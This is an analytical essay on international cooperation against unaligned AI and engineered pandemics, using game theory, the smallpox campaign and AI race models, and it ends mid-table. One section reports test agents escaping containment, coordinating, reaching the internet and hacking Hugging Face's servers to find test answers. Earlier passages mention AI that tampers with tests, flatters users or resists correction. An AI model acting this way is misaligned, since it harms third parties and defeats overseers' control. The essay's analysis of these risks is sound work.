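# International cooperation as a way to reduce the risks of unaligned AI and engineered pandemics

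## The two risks and why they cross borders

Governments have negotiated for decades over dangers that cross borders, such as infectious disease, ozone loss and nuclear war. Researchers who study global catastrophes have since added two that depend on newer technology: AI systems that escape human control, and pandemics that start with an engineered pathogen. Either could harm people in every country, wherever it began. A government that supervises its own companies and laboratories well is still exposed to risks from those abroad, which is why proposals for dealing with these risks so often involve international cooperation.

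### What the risks are

Unaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding some outputs over others rather than writing out goals by hand, so the goals a system learns may only resemble the intended ones. A weak system with a wrong goal is a nuisance. It might flatter its users or pass a programming test by tampering with the test. A system that can plan for days, write software and operate other computers can do far more harm in pursuit of the same goal. In the worst case, a system more capable than its supervisors prevents them from correcting it, and they never regain control. The harm can reach beyond the country where the system was developed, because software can run anywhere with suitable computers.

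An engineered pandemic begins when people release a pathogen they have modified or built, by accident or on purpose. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, pointed out in *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* that scientists have already rebuilt polio, the 1918 influenza strain and horsepox (a relative of smallpox) from scratch. It also explained that an engineered pathogen could be worse than anything in nature, because someone who wants to do harm can select for deadliness, which evolution does not do. Once such a pathogen spreads easily between people, travellers carry it abroad.

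The history that 80,000 Hours collected includes both accidental and deliberate releases of pathogens. An influenza strain that appeared in 1977 closely matched one from 1950, which is consistent with a vaccine trial gone wrong, and in 1979 a Soviet military laboratory accidentally released anthrax over a town, killing about 60 people. Small groups have also carried out attacks. Followers of the Rajneesh movement infected more than 750 people in Oregon with *Salmonella* in 1984, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. States have done the most harm. Japan's Unit 731 killed thousands of people in China with anthrax, cholera and plague during the Second World War. None of these was an engineered pandemic. The anthrax and *Salmonella* did not spread from country to country, and the 1977 strain, which did spread worldwide, was an old natural one.

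The remedies differ too. Better containment prevents accidents, control over materials and knowledge hampers small groups, and arms control addresses state weapons programmes. 80,000 Hours guessed that accidents are more likely but that deliberate releases are the greater danger overall, though it acknowledged that the data are limited. *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes a tabletop exercise at the Munich Security Conference that illustrates what a small group might do. In the exercise, a fictional extremist group uses AI tools to engineer a virus that infects more than 850 million people and kills 60 million. The organisers scripted those numbers, so they are not evidence of how likely such an attack is.

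The same division fits AI less neatly. Accident is the central case, since by definition nobody intended an unaligned system's goal. If a small group directs a capable system to attack a power grid, that is misuse, because the system is doing what its user wants. Poor security at an AI developer could lead to either accident or misuse. A government may use AI as a weapon, or may build a powerful system in haste and lose control of it.

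### How likely they are

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. They concern existential catastrophe, meaning an event that kills humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Ord put the chance of one over the following hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Together, these make up roughly four fifths of his total of 1 in 6 for all causes.

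These estimates are one author's judgement, and Ord presented them that way. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, quotes his request that readers treat the numbers as neither precise nor completely objective. He wanted to convey orders of magnitude, so the gap between 1 in 10 and 1 in 30 is too small to support strong conclusions. Four years after the book, Ord (2024) reviewed the main risks again in *The Precipice revisited* and found mixed news on pandemics, because COVID-19 had exposed weak global institutions but had also spurred vaccine development.

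Most other estimates of biological risk are lower than Ord's. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected estimates from subject experts and experienced forecasters, and 80,000 Hours reported the range between the groups' medians. For human extinction through a biological event, the range was 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, but the low end is still more than a thousand times smaller than Ord's figure. For a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of the world's population by 2100, the range was 4–10%. 80,000 Hours warned that there is little evidence anyone can forecast decades ahead, and that the tournament's experts already worked on catastrophic risks, which may have raised their estimates.

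*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a forum post, estimates a 5.7% chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and a 6.0% chance through other routes that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The post is useful mainly for separating these two kinds of risk, since nobody knows enough to justify such precise figures. If the split is even roughly right, work on unaligned AI alone addresses about half of what people mean by AI risk.

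Fodor (2020) argued in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* that Ord greatly overestimated both the AI risk and the pandemic risk. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, considered the field's prevailing approach too flawed and risky to rely on and called for a wider range of definitions and tools. They also noted that much of the field's money came from a few donors. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked, had received over $14 million from one foundation, Open Philanthropy.

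The case for cooperation does not depend on the extinction figures, however. One per cent of the world's population is more than 80 million people, and a 4–10% chance of losing that many would give governments a reason to act even if they cared only about their own living citizens. The argument holds only if the risks are real, and the evidence on whether they are is better in 2026 than it was when Ord wrote.

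### An AI break-in and a laboratory trial

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer over many steps) a program with a security flaw. The agent has to exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. To see what the agents could do, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

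The agents got round both restrictions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they turned an internal software service into a message board, found a way onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned communication between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Most agents already had the right string but kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it.

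This fits the definition of unaligned behaviour. OpenAI wanted to measure skill, but the agents pursued a passing score, and some of them continued after reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. It is also evidence that such behaviour can do damage outside the developer's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate.

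The incident is not evidence of an AI that wanted to harm anyone or seize power. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and was not trying to break things (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's staff were able to stop the runs once they understood what was happening. The outside check on OpenAI's account was narrow, because OpenAI had asked the independent investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

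The break-in also revealed nothing that another government could have done about it, since a single company's test had gone wrong. But OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Researchers told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. If they are right, containment will depend on how careful many developers are, whichever countries they work in.

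For biology, the most direct evidence weighs tentatively against the common worry that language models could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the models' safety filters off. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with language models achieved (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

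So the models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but the trial can't rule one out. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with language models did get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from a slight hindrance (0.74) to a substantial help (2.62).

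The trial also tested only novices and left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, including several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Repeating the trial with 2026 models might well show a larger effect. It would still measure only one step towards an attack, and we can't derive a probability of catastrophe from such a trial or from the Hugging Face break-in.

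### Why states do too little about shared dangers

Protection from either risk is a global public good, meaning that no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. If strict laboratory rules in Brazil prevent a pandemic, Norway is safer too, and Brazil cannot charge it for the protection. Countries are therefore tempted to free ride, or benefit from others' efforts without contributing.

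Two simple games show how free riding can arise and when it need not. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to adopt safeguards. Adopting them costs a country 3 units and benefits both countries by 2 units each. The table lists A's result first and B's second.

| | B adopts safeguards | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts safeguards** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

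If B adopts, A gets 2 by staying out and only 1 by adopting too. If B does not, A gets 0 by staying out and loses 1 by adopting alone. The same holds for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by staying out whatever the other does, yet both end up with 0 when they could have had 1 by adopting together.

With more countries, the loss can grow very large. Ohl (2021), in *International cooperation as a tool to reduce two existential risks*, imagined 193 countries that each gain $10 billion by polluting and each impose a cost of $5 billion on every other country. If all of them pollute, each is $950 billion worse off. If only one country abstained, it would lose $960 billion, so every country pollutes. Much of the hope for cooperation lies in things that real governments can do but the model rules out, such as talking beforehand and punishing a defector in the next round.

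Now suppose that the safeguards protect nobody unless both countries have them. Each country still gives up 3 to adopt them, and each gains 4 if both do.

| | B adopts safeguards | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts safeguards** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A does not** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

A country can no longer gain by free riding, because neither benefits unless both contribute. A holds back for fear of losing 3 and getting nothing in return. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. With these numbers, A should adopt the safeguards only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to adopt them. Better information about B can therefore be enough to produce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, such information would not change either country's choice, and the countries would need penalties, rewards or the prospect of future dealings to alter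 the payoffs.

Which game describes a risk depends partly on what governments want. Ohl thought cooperation was more likely on engineered pandemics, which would probably be bad for everyone, than on AI, where a government may hope that a system built to reflect its own values will give it a strategic advantage. The realist school of international relations calls this kind of advantage over other states a relative gain. Xiao explained in *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks* that realists expect a state to consider how much its partner gains from an agreement as well as what it gains itself, and to worry that the partner will cheat. A government that thinks this way may refuse a deal that would leave both countries safer.

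### Treaties, political commitments and standards

A binding treaty creates obligations under international law only for the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is a binding treaty that bans biological weapons, but it has no system for verifying that its members comply. Even members are hard to compel. The Regulatory Review's *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks* pointed out that states could not lawfully take every action needed to force a reluctant signatory to comply.

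Political commitments, such as those made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, are public promises without legal force. Governments can usually agree on them faster than on treaties, since no parliament has to ratify them, but can also abandon them with little consequence beyond embarrassment. Technical standards set out how to do a particular job, such as testing an AI model before release or checking what customers request from a company that makes DNA to order. Standards aren't binding in themselves, but regulators can write them into national law, buyers can insist on them, and companies in countries that have signed nothing may adopt them to keep their customers.

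Ohl argued for more money and effort to go into international cooperation on both risks in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their donations and careers to do as much good as possible. He argued that both risks depend mostly on whichever actor takes the least care, which makes safety from them what economists call a weakest-link good. In his view, cooperation is unusually valuable because it can raise the standard of care among actors that no single government controls, and it deserves more support because few organisations work on it.

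## Whose effort determines the risk

Ohl's view that the least careful actor sets the level of safety rests on an assumption about how separate efforts combine. If ten countries each make their laboratories a little safer, the improvements may add up, or they may achieve almost nothing because an eleventh country did not join. How efforts combine determines which countries an agreement has to include, and whether reluctant ones need help to take part or penalties for staying out.

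### Rules for combining contributions

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. The amount everyone gets is set by the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule and by the largest under the best-shot rule. In the table, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the contributions of *n* countries, and *G* is the level of protection they all share. The last column gives *G* for three countries that contribute 2, 5 and 9 units.

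| Rule | Formula | Result for 2, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | *G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ | 16 |
| Weakest link | *G* = min(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ) | 2 |
| Best shot | *G* = max(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ) | 9 |

If the middle country raises its contribution from 5 to 6, the sum rises to 17, but the weakest-link and best-shot results do not change.

The benefit of cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of all countries' cuts, because a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* retells Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link, an island where the lowest dyke determines how well everyone is protected from flooding. A system for deflecting asteroids is a best-shot good, since one country could build it and make every country safer. Buchholz and Sandler's 2021 survey of global public goods also covers intermediate rules. With a "weaker-link"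 good, for instance, the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count.

In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, used the three rules to explain why some global efforts succeed and others fail. His book *Why cooperate?* (2007) also has a chapter on mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do. Restraint can resemble a weakest-link good, because a single violation may undo everyone else's efforts, but it also requires each state to give up something it would like to keep. Barrett's 2006 example was the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A complete ban may leave every country better off, yet each may prefer to keep using some of the chemicals while all the others stop.

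People may also disagree about whether they want the result of restraint. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) objected to Barrett's counting bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly argued that the concept is useful because some outcomes are plainly good for everyone, whatever their moral commitments, and that these bans are not among them. Preventing an engineered pandemic easily meets that standard, but a long halt to AI development might not, because people who expect cures and wealth from AI would count the halt as a loss.

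### The smallpox campaign

Eradicating a disease comes closest to a pure weakest-link good, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. Smallpox is the only human disease that a campaign has eradicated. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign, smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people a year. Rich countries had already eliminated it at home but kept vaccinating in case it came back.

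In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett estimates the benefit of eradication at about $1.35 billion a year. At least $1 billion of this went to developing countries, mainly through lives saved, and $350 million to industrial countries, which could stop vaccinating. Discounted at 3% a year, this benefit is worth about $45 billion today if it continues forever. International assistance to the campaign cost $98 million, for a benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1.

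That ratio leaves out what poorer countries paid themselves. The countries where smallpox still circulated spent another $200 million, according to the Center for Global Development, and including that lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1. Barrett used the lower cost because he was counting only what eradication added to the cost of ordinary disease control. Very few public investments have had as high a return by either measure.

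With returns like these, free riding should not have been a problem. Eradicating smallpox was an assurance game. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, the last one has a strong reason to do the same, because it can then stop vaccinating for good.

But some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help, however much they wanted to. The campaign supplied them with vaccines and kits for collecting specimens and sending them to laboratories, and a new two-pronged needle made vaccination easier. From 1973 the campaign concentrated on the last five countries with the disease, where health workers searched for outbreaks and contained each one. Somalia recorded the last naturally occurring case in 1977. After two more years of searching, the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

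Barrett (2007) concluded in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the eradication campaign nearly failed, partly because it struggled to raise money. Eradication was a weakest-link problem because every country had to eliminate the disease, but funding for the countries that needed help depended on the donors' combined contributions. Each rich country could therefore hope that the others would pay, and Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* describes how free riding among donors held the campaign back. The Center for Global Development estimates that every 26 days, the United States now saves as much as it contributed to the campaign.

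Luck also played a part. The preface to the task force's volume suggests that eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, which the WHO could not have brought about. So the campaign is evidence that countries can secure a weakest-link good, but also that they can come close to failing even when nearly everything favours cooperation. Ohl acknowledged that AI and engineered pandemics are harder cases. The costs and benefits of eradicating smallpox were fairly certain, and no country could gain a strategic advantage by keeping the disease.

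### Testing the weakest-link claim

Ohl argues that an AI system could improve very quickly until it far exceeded human abilities. If such a system were unaligned, it might stop any rival project that could oppose it. One failure would then be enough to cause a disaster, and it would most likely come from the country or group that cared least about safety. For pandemics, the argument is that making dangerous pathogens is becoming easier for people with modest skills and budgets, and that a pathogen they release in any country could spread to all the others.

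Ohl's view on biology has some support from Barrett, who in a 2006 chapter classed defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good for the same reason. Barrett added that a country is likely to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines, because it gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit from preventing an attack and cannot count on others to prevent one.

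It is true that one failure can harm everyone. But it does not follow that the least careful actor alone determines the risk, because a careful actor can also have an accident. Suppose that each actor *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that the actors' failures are independent of one another. The world avoids catastrophe only if every one of them does, so the total risk is

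*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose there are ten actors, which could be companies, laboratories or states. Nine are careful, with a risk of 1% each, and one is reckless, with a risk of 10%. These numbers are only for illustration. The table compares this formula with a strict weakest-link rule, under which the total risk equals that of the worst actor.

| Situation | Independent risks | Strict weakest link |
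|---|---|---|
| Nine actors at 1%, one at 10% | 17.8% | 10% |
| Reckless actor brought down to 1% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Careful actors brought down to zero | 10% | 10% |

Under the strict rule, making the careful actors safer doesn't reduce the risk at all. If the risks are independent, reforming the reckless actor reduces the total risk about as much as making all nine careful ones perfectly safe. In that case, Ohl is right that one reckless actor can matter as much as many careful ones combined, but the claim is wrong if it means that the careful actors hardly matter.

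The reckless actor is a better target for risk reduction mostly because it has ten percentage points of risk to remove, and the first few may be easy to remove if it has skipped basic precautions. The effect of each point is nearly the same for every actor. By the formula, taking one point off the reckless actor's risk lowers the total by 0.91 points, and taking one off a careful actor's risk lowers it by 0.83. When the individual risks are small, the total is close to their sum, so safety behaves more like a sum than a minimum.

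Many careful actors can together create a large risk. If each of a hundred actors has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. An agreement that dealt only with the worst offenders would not reduce this risk. To do that, an agreement would have to make everyone safer or reduce the number of places that do the most dangerous work.

All this assumes that failures are independent. An accident in one laboratory usually has little to do with an accident in another, so the formula suits laboratory safety fairly well. But AI developers train their systems in similar ways, and a flaw in a shared method could make several systems fail at once. In the extreme case, the careful developers' systems would fail only when the reckless developer's system failed too. The total risk would then equal the largest single risk, which is the strict weakest-link rule. Real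 AI projects probably fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme, but nobody has measured where.

Ohl's argument about AI implies that if the first very capable system settles the outcome, only the project that finishes first matters, and that project may not be the least careful one. The total risk is then an average of the projects' risks, weighted by each project's chance of finishing first. Suppose the percentages in the example are now the chance that each project's system would be unaligned. If all ten projects are equally likely to finish first, the risk is 1.9%. If the reckless project has a 50% chance of finishing first because it spends less time on safety, the risk is 5.5%. A reckless project that is far behind adds little risk, so recklessness is most dangerous when it also makes a project faster. Models of AI races examine this trade-off between safety and speed.

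### Protection that one country can supply

Some forms of protection follow the best-shot rule. If researchers in one country find and publish a reliable way to make AI systems pursue their intended goals, developers everywhere can use it. The same is true of a vaccine design or a better method for detecting new pathogens.

Polio vaccines are a good precedent. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed the two main types in the United States, with money from a private charity, the March of Dimes, and health workers now use them around the world. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett argued that the country that benefits most will probably pay alone, if it has to, when its own gain exceeds the whole cost. The United States met that condition for polio. If only the combined benefits of several countries exceed the cost, they have to coordinate, as European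 governments did when they set up the particle physics laboratory CERN. Vaccines for tropical diseases often don't meet the first condition, because the countries that need them most are poor.

Rich countries would probably have enough reason to develop a vaccine against an engineered pandemic, because they would be in danger too. It is less clear whether AI developers have enough reason to do alignment research. A developer gains from a more reliable product but receives only a small part of the benefit of preventing a worldwide catastrophe, so it may do less of this research than would be best for everyone.

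Ohl accepted that the weakest-link classification might be wrong, and that donors should put more into technical research if it is. For pandemics, Ohl imagined a device that could make a vaccine against any virus within seconds of contact with an infected person's saliva. It would make almost any outbreak harmless, whoever caused it. For AI, Ohl conceded that the first powerful system could also reduce the risk, because if it is aligned with human values, it could prevent anyone from building an unaligned one. Someone who is confident that a particular project will finish first, with little risk of a race, should therefore concentrate on making that project safe. Ohl also cited the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2008 that concentrated local efforts such as technical research are probably faster and easier than action that needs majority support.

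A discovery protects people only once they use it. Salk and Sabin developed effective polio vaccines, but eradicating the disease still requires the WHO's campaign to reach children in every country where the virus circulates. Similarly, the developers who most need an alignment method may not use it if it slows their system down or makes it more expensive. Methods with little effect on speed or expense would spread much more easily. Technical research can therefore make cooperation easier by making precautions less burdensome, but it can replace cooperation only if the remedy is so cheap or so useful that everyone adopts it unprompted.

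For the first aligned AI to restrain the rest, its owners would need a long lead, enough evidence that the system was aligned, and the power to stop projects in other countries. Governments that expected a rival to gain such power would have a strong reason to get there first, and might neglect safety to do so. A best-shot strategy for AI could therefore start an unsafe race.

### When help is enough

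A pure weakest-link problem has fairly gentle remedies. Countries that want to be safe but lack the means need money, equipment and training, as they did with smallpox. Countries that have the means but doubt their neighbours need credible information about what those neighbours are doing. Anomaly concluded more broadly from Barrett's account that each nation has a reason to support the development and stability of all the others, since a failed state could be the weak link in an effort that protects everyone.

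A treaty may be the wrong instrument, because states can stay out of it and a single state's absence can undermine the result. Barrett's chapter gives the WHO as an alternative. Under its constitution, health regulations adopted by the World Health Assembly bind every member state except those that explicitly reject them, so a government that refuses has to do so openly.

Experiments give some support to this more hopeful view of weakest-link goods. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free riding would be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, and their participants' choices strongly confirmed this. Free riding is less tempting under the weakest-link rule because a person who gives less than the others reduces what everybody gets, including themselves. Under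 the best-shot rule, people are tempted to wait for someone else to contribute.

Cooperation under the weakest-link rule becomes much harder, however, when nobody knows how much effort is enough. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports experiments in which groups had to reach a threshold of contributions without knowing exactly where it was. This uncertainty did not affect contributions when they were added together, but it was especially damaging under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for one person's low contribution. Non-binding pledges improved a group's chances, particularly under the weakest-link rule. Governments face a similar problem because nobody knows how much caution is enough to keep advanced AI under control, so non-binding political commitments may be more useful than they seem. The comparison is limited, though, because volunteers in an experiment have far less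 at stake than governments do.

Help and reassurance are no longer enough when being careful means giving up a competitive lead. In the earlier example of an assurance game, each country gets 1 if both adopt safeguards, and a country that stays out gets 0. Suppose a country that stays out while the other adopts also gains a lead worth 2. If it expects its rival to adopt, it can get 2 by staying out and only 1 by adopting. If it expects its rival to stay out, it still loses 3 by adopting alone and nothing by staying out. Each country therefore does better by staying out whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Any lead worth more than 1 would have the same effect. Cooperation then requires enforcement, such as the ozone treaty's restrictions on trade with countries outside it.

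Both situations arise in biology. A government with an insecure laboratory may gain nothing from leaving it insecure and welcome money to fix it, whereas one with a secret weapons programme has chosen to run the risk. For AI the competitive case is probably more common, because a company that spends time on testing can lose customers and a government that does so may lose a military advantage. Countries that are far behind in AI are an exception, because they have little advantage to lose and might accept help with security and testing as readily as poorer countries accepted smallpox vaccines.

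### The unilateralist's curse

Careful and well-meaning actors can cause harm even when none of them wants to get ahead. Suppose several laboratories could each publish instructions for making a virus more transmissible. All want to do what is best for the world, but each has to judge for itself whether publication would help defenders more than attackers. Any one of them can make the information public, so the outcome depends on whichever laboratory is most optimistic about publishing, and the most optimistic judgement in a group is likely to be too optimistic.

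Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Its size depends on how many actors can act alone. If publication would do harm, and each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would do good, the chance that at least one of ten laboratories publishes is 65%, assuming they judge independently. The calculation is the same as for independent accidents, but each failure here is an honest error of judgement.

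Each actor can reduce this risk by giving weight to the others' views before doing something irreversible. If the ten laboratories published only when a majority agreed, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 1 in 7,000. In practice the chance would be higher, because experts read the same papers and overlook the same things, but even a partial exchange of views would prevent some errors. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because the developer cannot recall them once others have copied them.

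When a group makes decisions together and any member can veto an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and useful research may never appear. A majority rule prevents any single member from deciding for everyone, but it works only among actors who are willing to be outvoted.

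## How competition makes AI more dangerous

A developer or government that would be careful on its own may skip some precautions in a race, because they take time that a rival can use to get ahead. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of such races. The models can't predict how likely a disaster is, but they show which conditions make skipping precautions more tempting.

### A model of the race

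In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* (its skill and resources) and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams never finish, so their precautions don't affect the outcome.

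Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, while another has a capability of 1.2 and chooses 0.4. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.8, so the less capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the more capable team had won, the chance would have been 10%.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

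Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams know only that each capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and cutting corners gains a team little.

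If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ* on average. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or the team chooses complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* = 1 and two fully hostile teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%.

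### Rivals, enmity and information

The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with *µ* set to 2. The columns differ in what the teams know about capabilities.

| | Nobody's capability | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

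The race is safer here when teams are less hostile to each other and when there are fewer of them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. If three of the five fully hostile teams in the first column merged, the risk would fall from 60% to 33%.

Surprisingly, the risk can be higher when teams know each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team usually wins only when all the others are weak too. If the teams know everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, or complete safety if the lead is at least *e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of only 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster. One close rival is enough to create this danger, and a leader is more likely to have one close rival than to have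 only weak rivals.

These results have exceptions. For two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's. Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

The model also does not imply that secrecy is good overall. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though only those near the front of the race are likely to put much pressure on the others.

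### Luck and falling behind

In the original model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the state with the lower score a chance. If the leading state's score is higher by *d*, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and 88% when *m* is 10. The more decisive the race, the more a state gains by cutting corners, and the higher the risk usually is.

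Luck also changes how information affects the danger. In the main numerical example, knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, information mainly reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart in capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Good information might have calmed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 gave the United States accurate information about a close rival, and President Eisenhower responded by speeding up the American satellite programme. These cases help explain the model but do little to test it,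 since nobody can measure how decisive a race is during it.

The race to develop AI may be fairly decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected high decisiveness where a new technology is a further version of an existing one, as many new AI models are. They also considered races in which the risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. States then invest even less in safety, because each can free ride on the other's precautions. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that AI is also this kind of race, since it happened during an internal test, before anyone had won.

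*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents another model, in which rival states can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that has fallen behind waits if the rivalry is moderate or if it has little chance of winning. But if the rivals are very hostile and the gap is modest, it may gamble on an unsafe version because it has no other way to win. That state would become more careful if it caught up.

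Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A government has advisers and far more to lose than a volunteer, so it may behave differently, but its leaders could feel the same temptation.

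### When fear of disaster makes caution worthwhile

All these models assume that racers care about disaster. A simple game shows how much they need to care before caution is in their interest. Two sides, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time. In a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each side loses *L*. The table shows the chance of disaster and the average results for A and B at three values of *L*.

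| | Chance of disaster | *L* = 50 | *L* = 150 | *L* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both careful** | 5% | 45, 45 | 40, 40 | 37.5, 37.5 |
| **Only A rushes** | 20% | 54, 6 | 34, −14 | 24, −24 |
| **Both rush** | 30% | 20, 20 | −10, −10 | −25, −25 |

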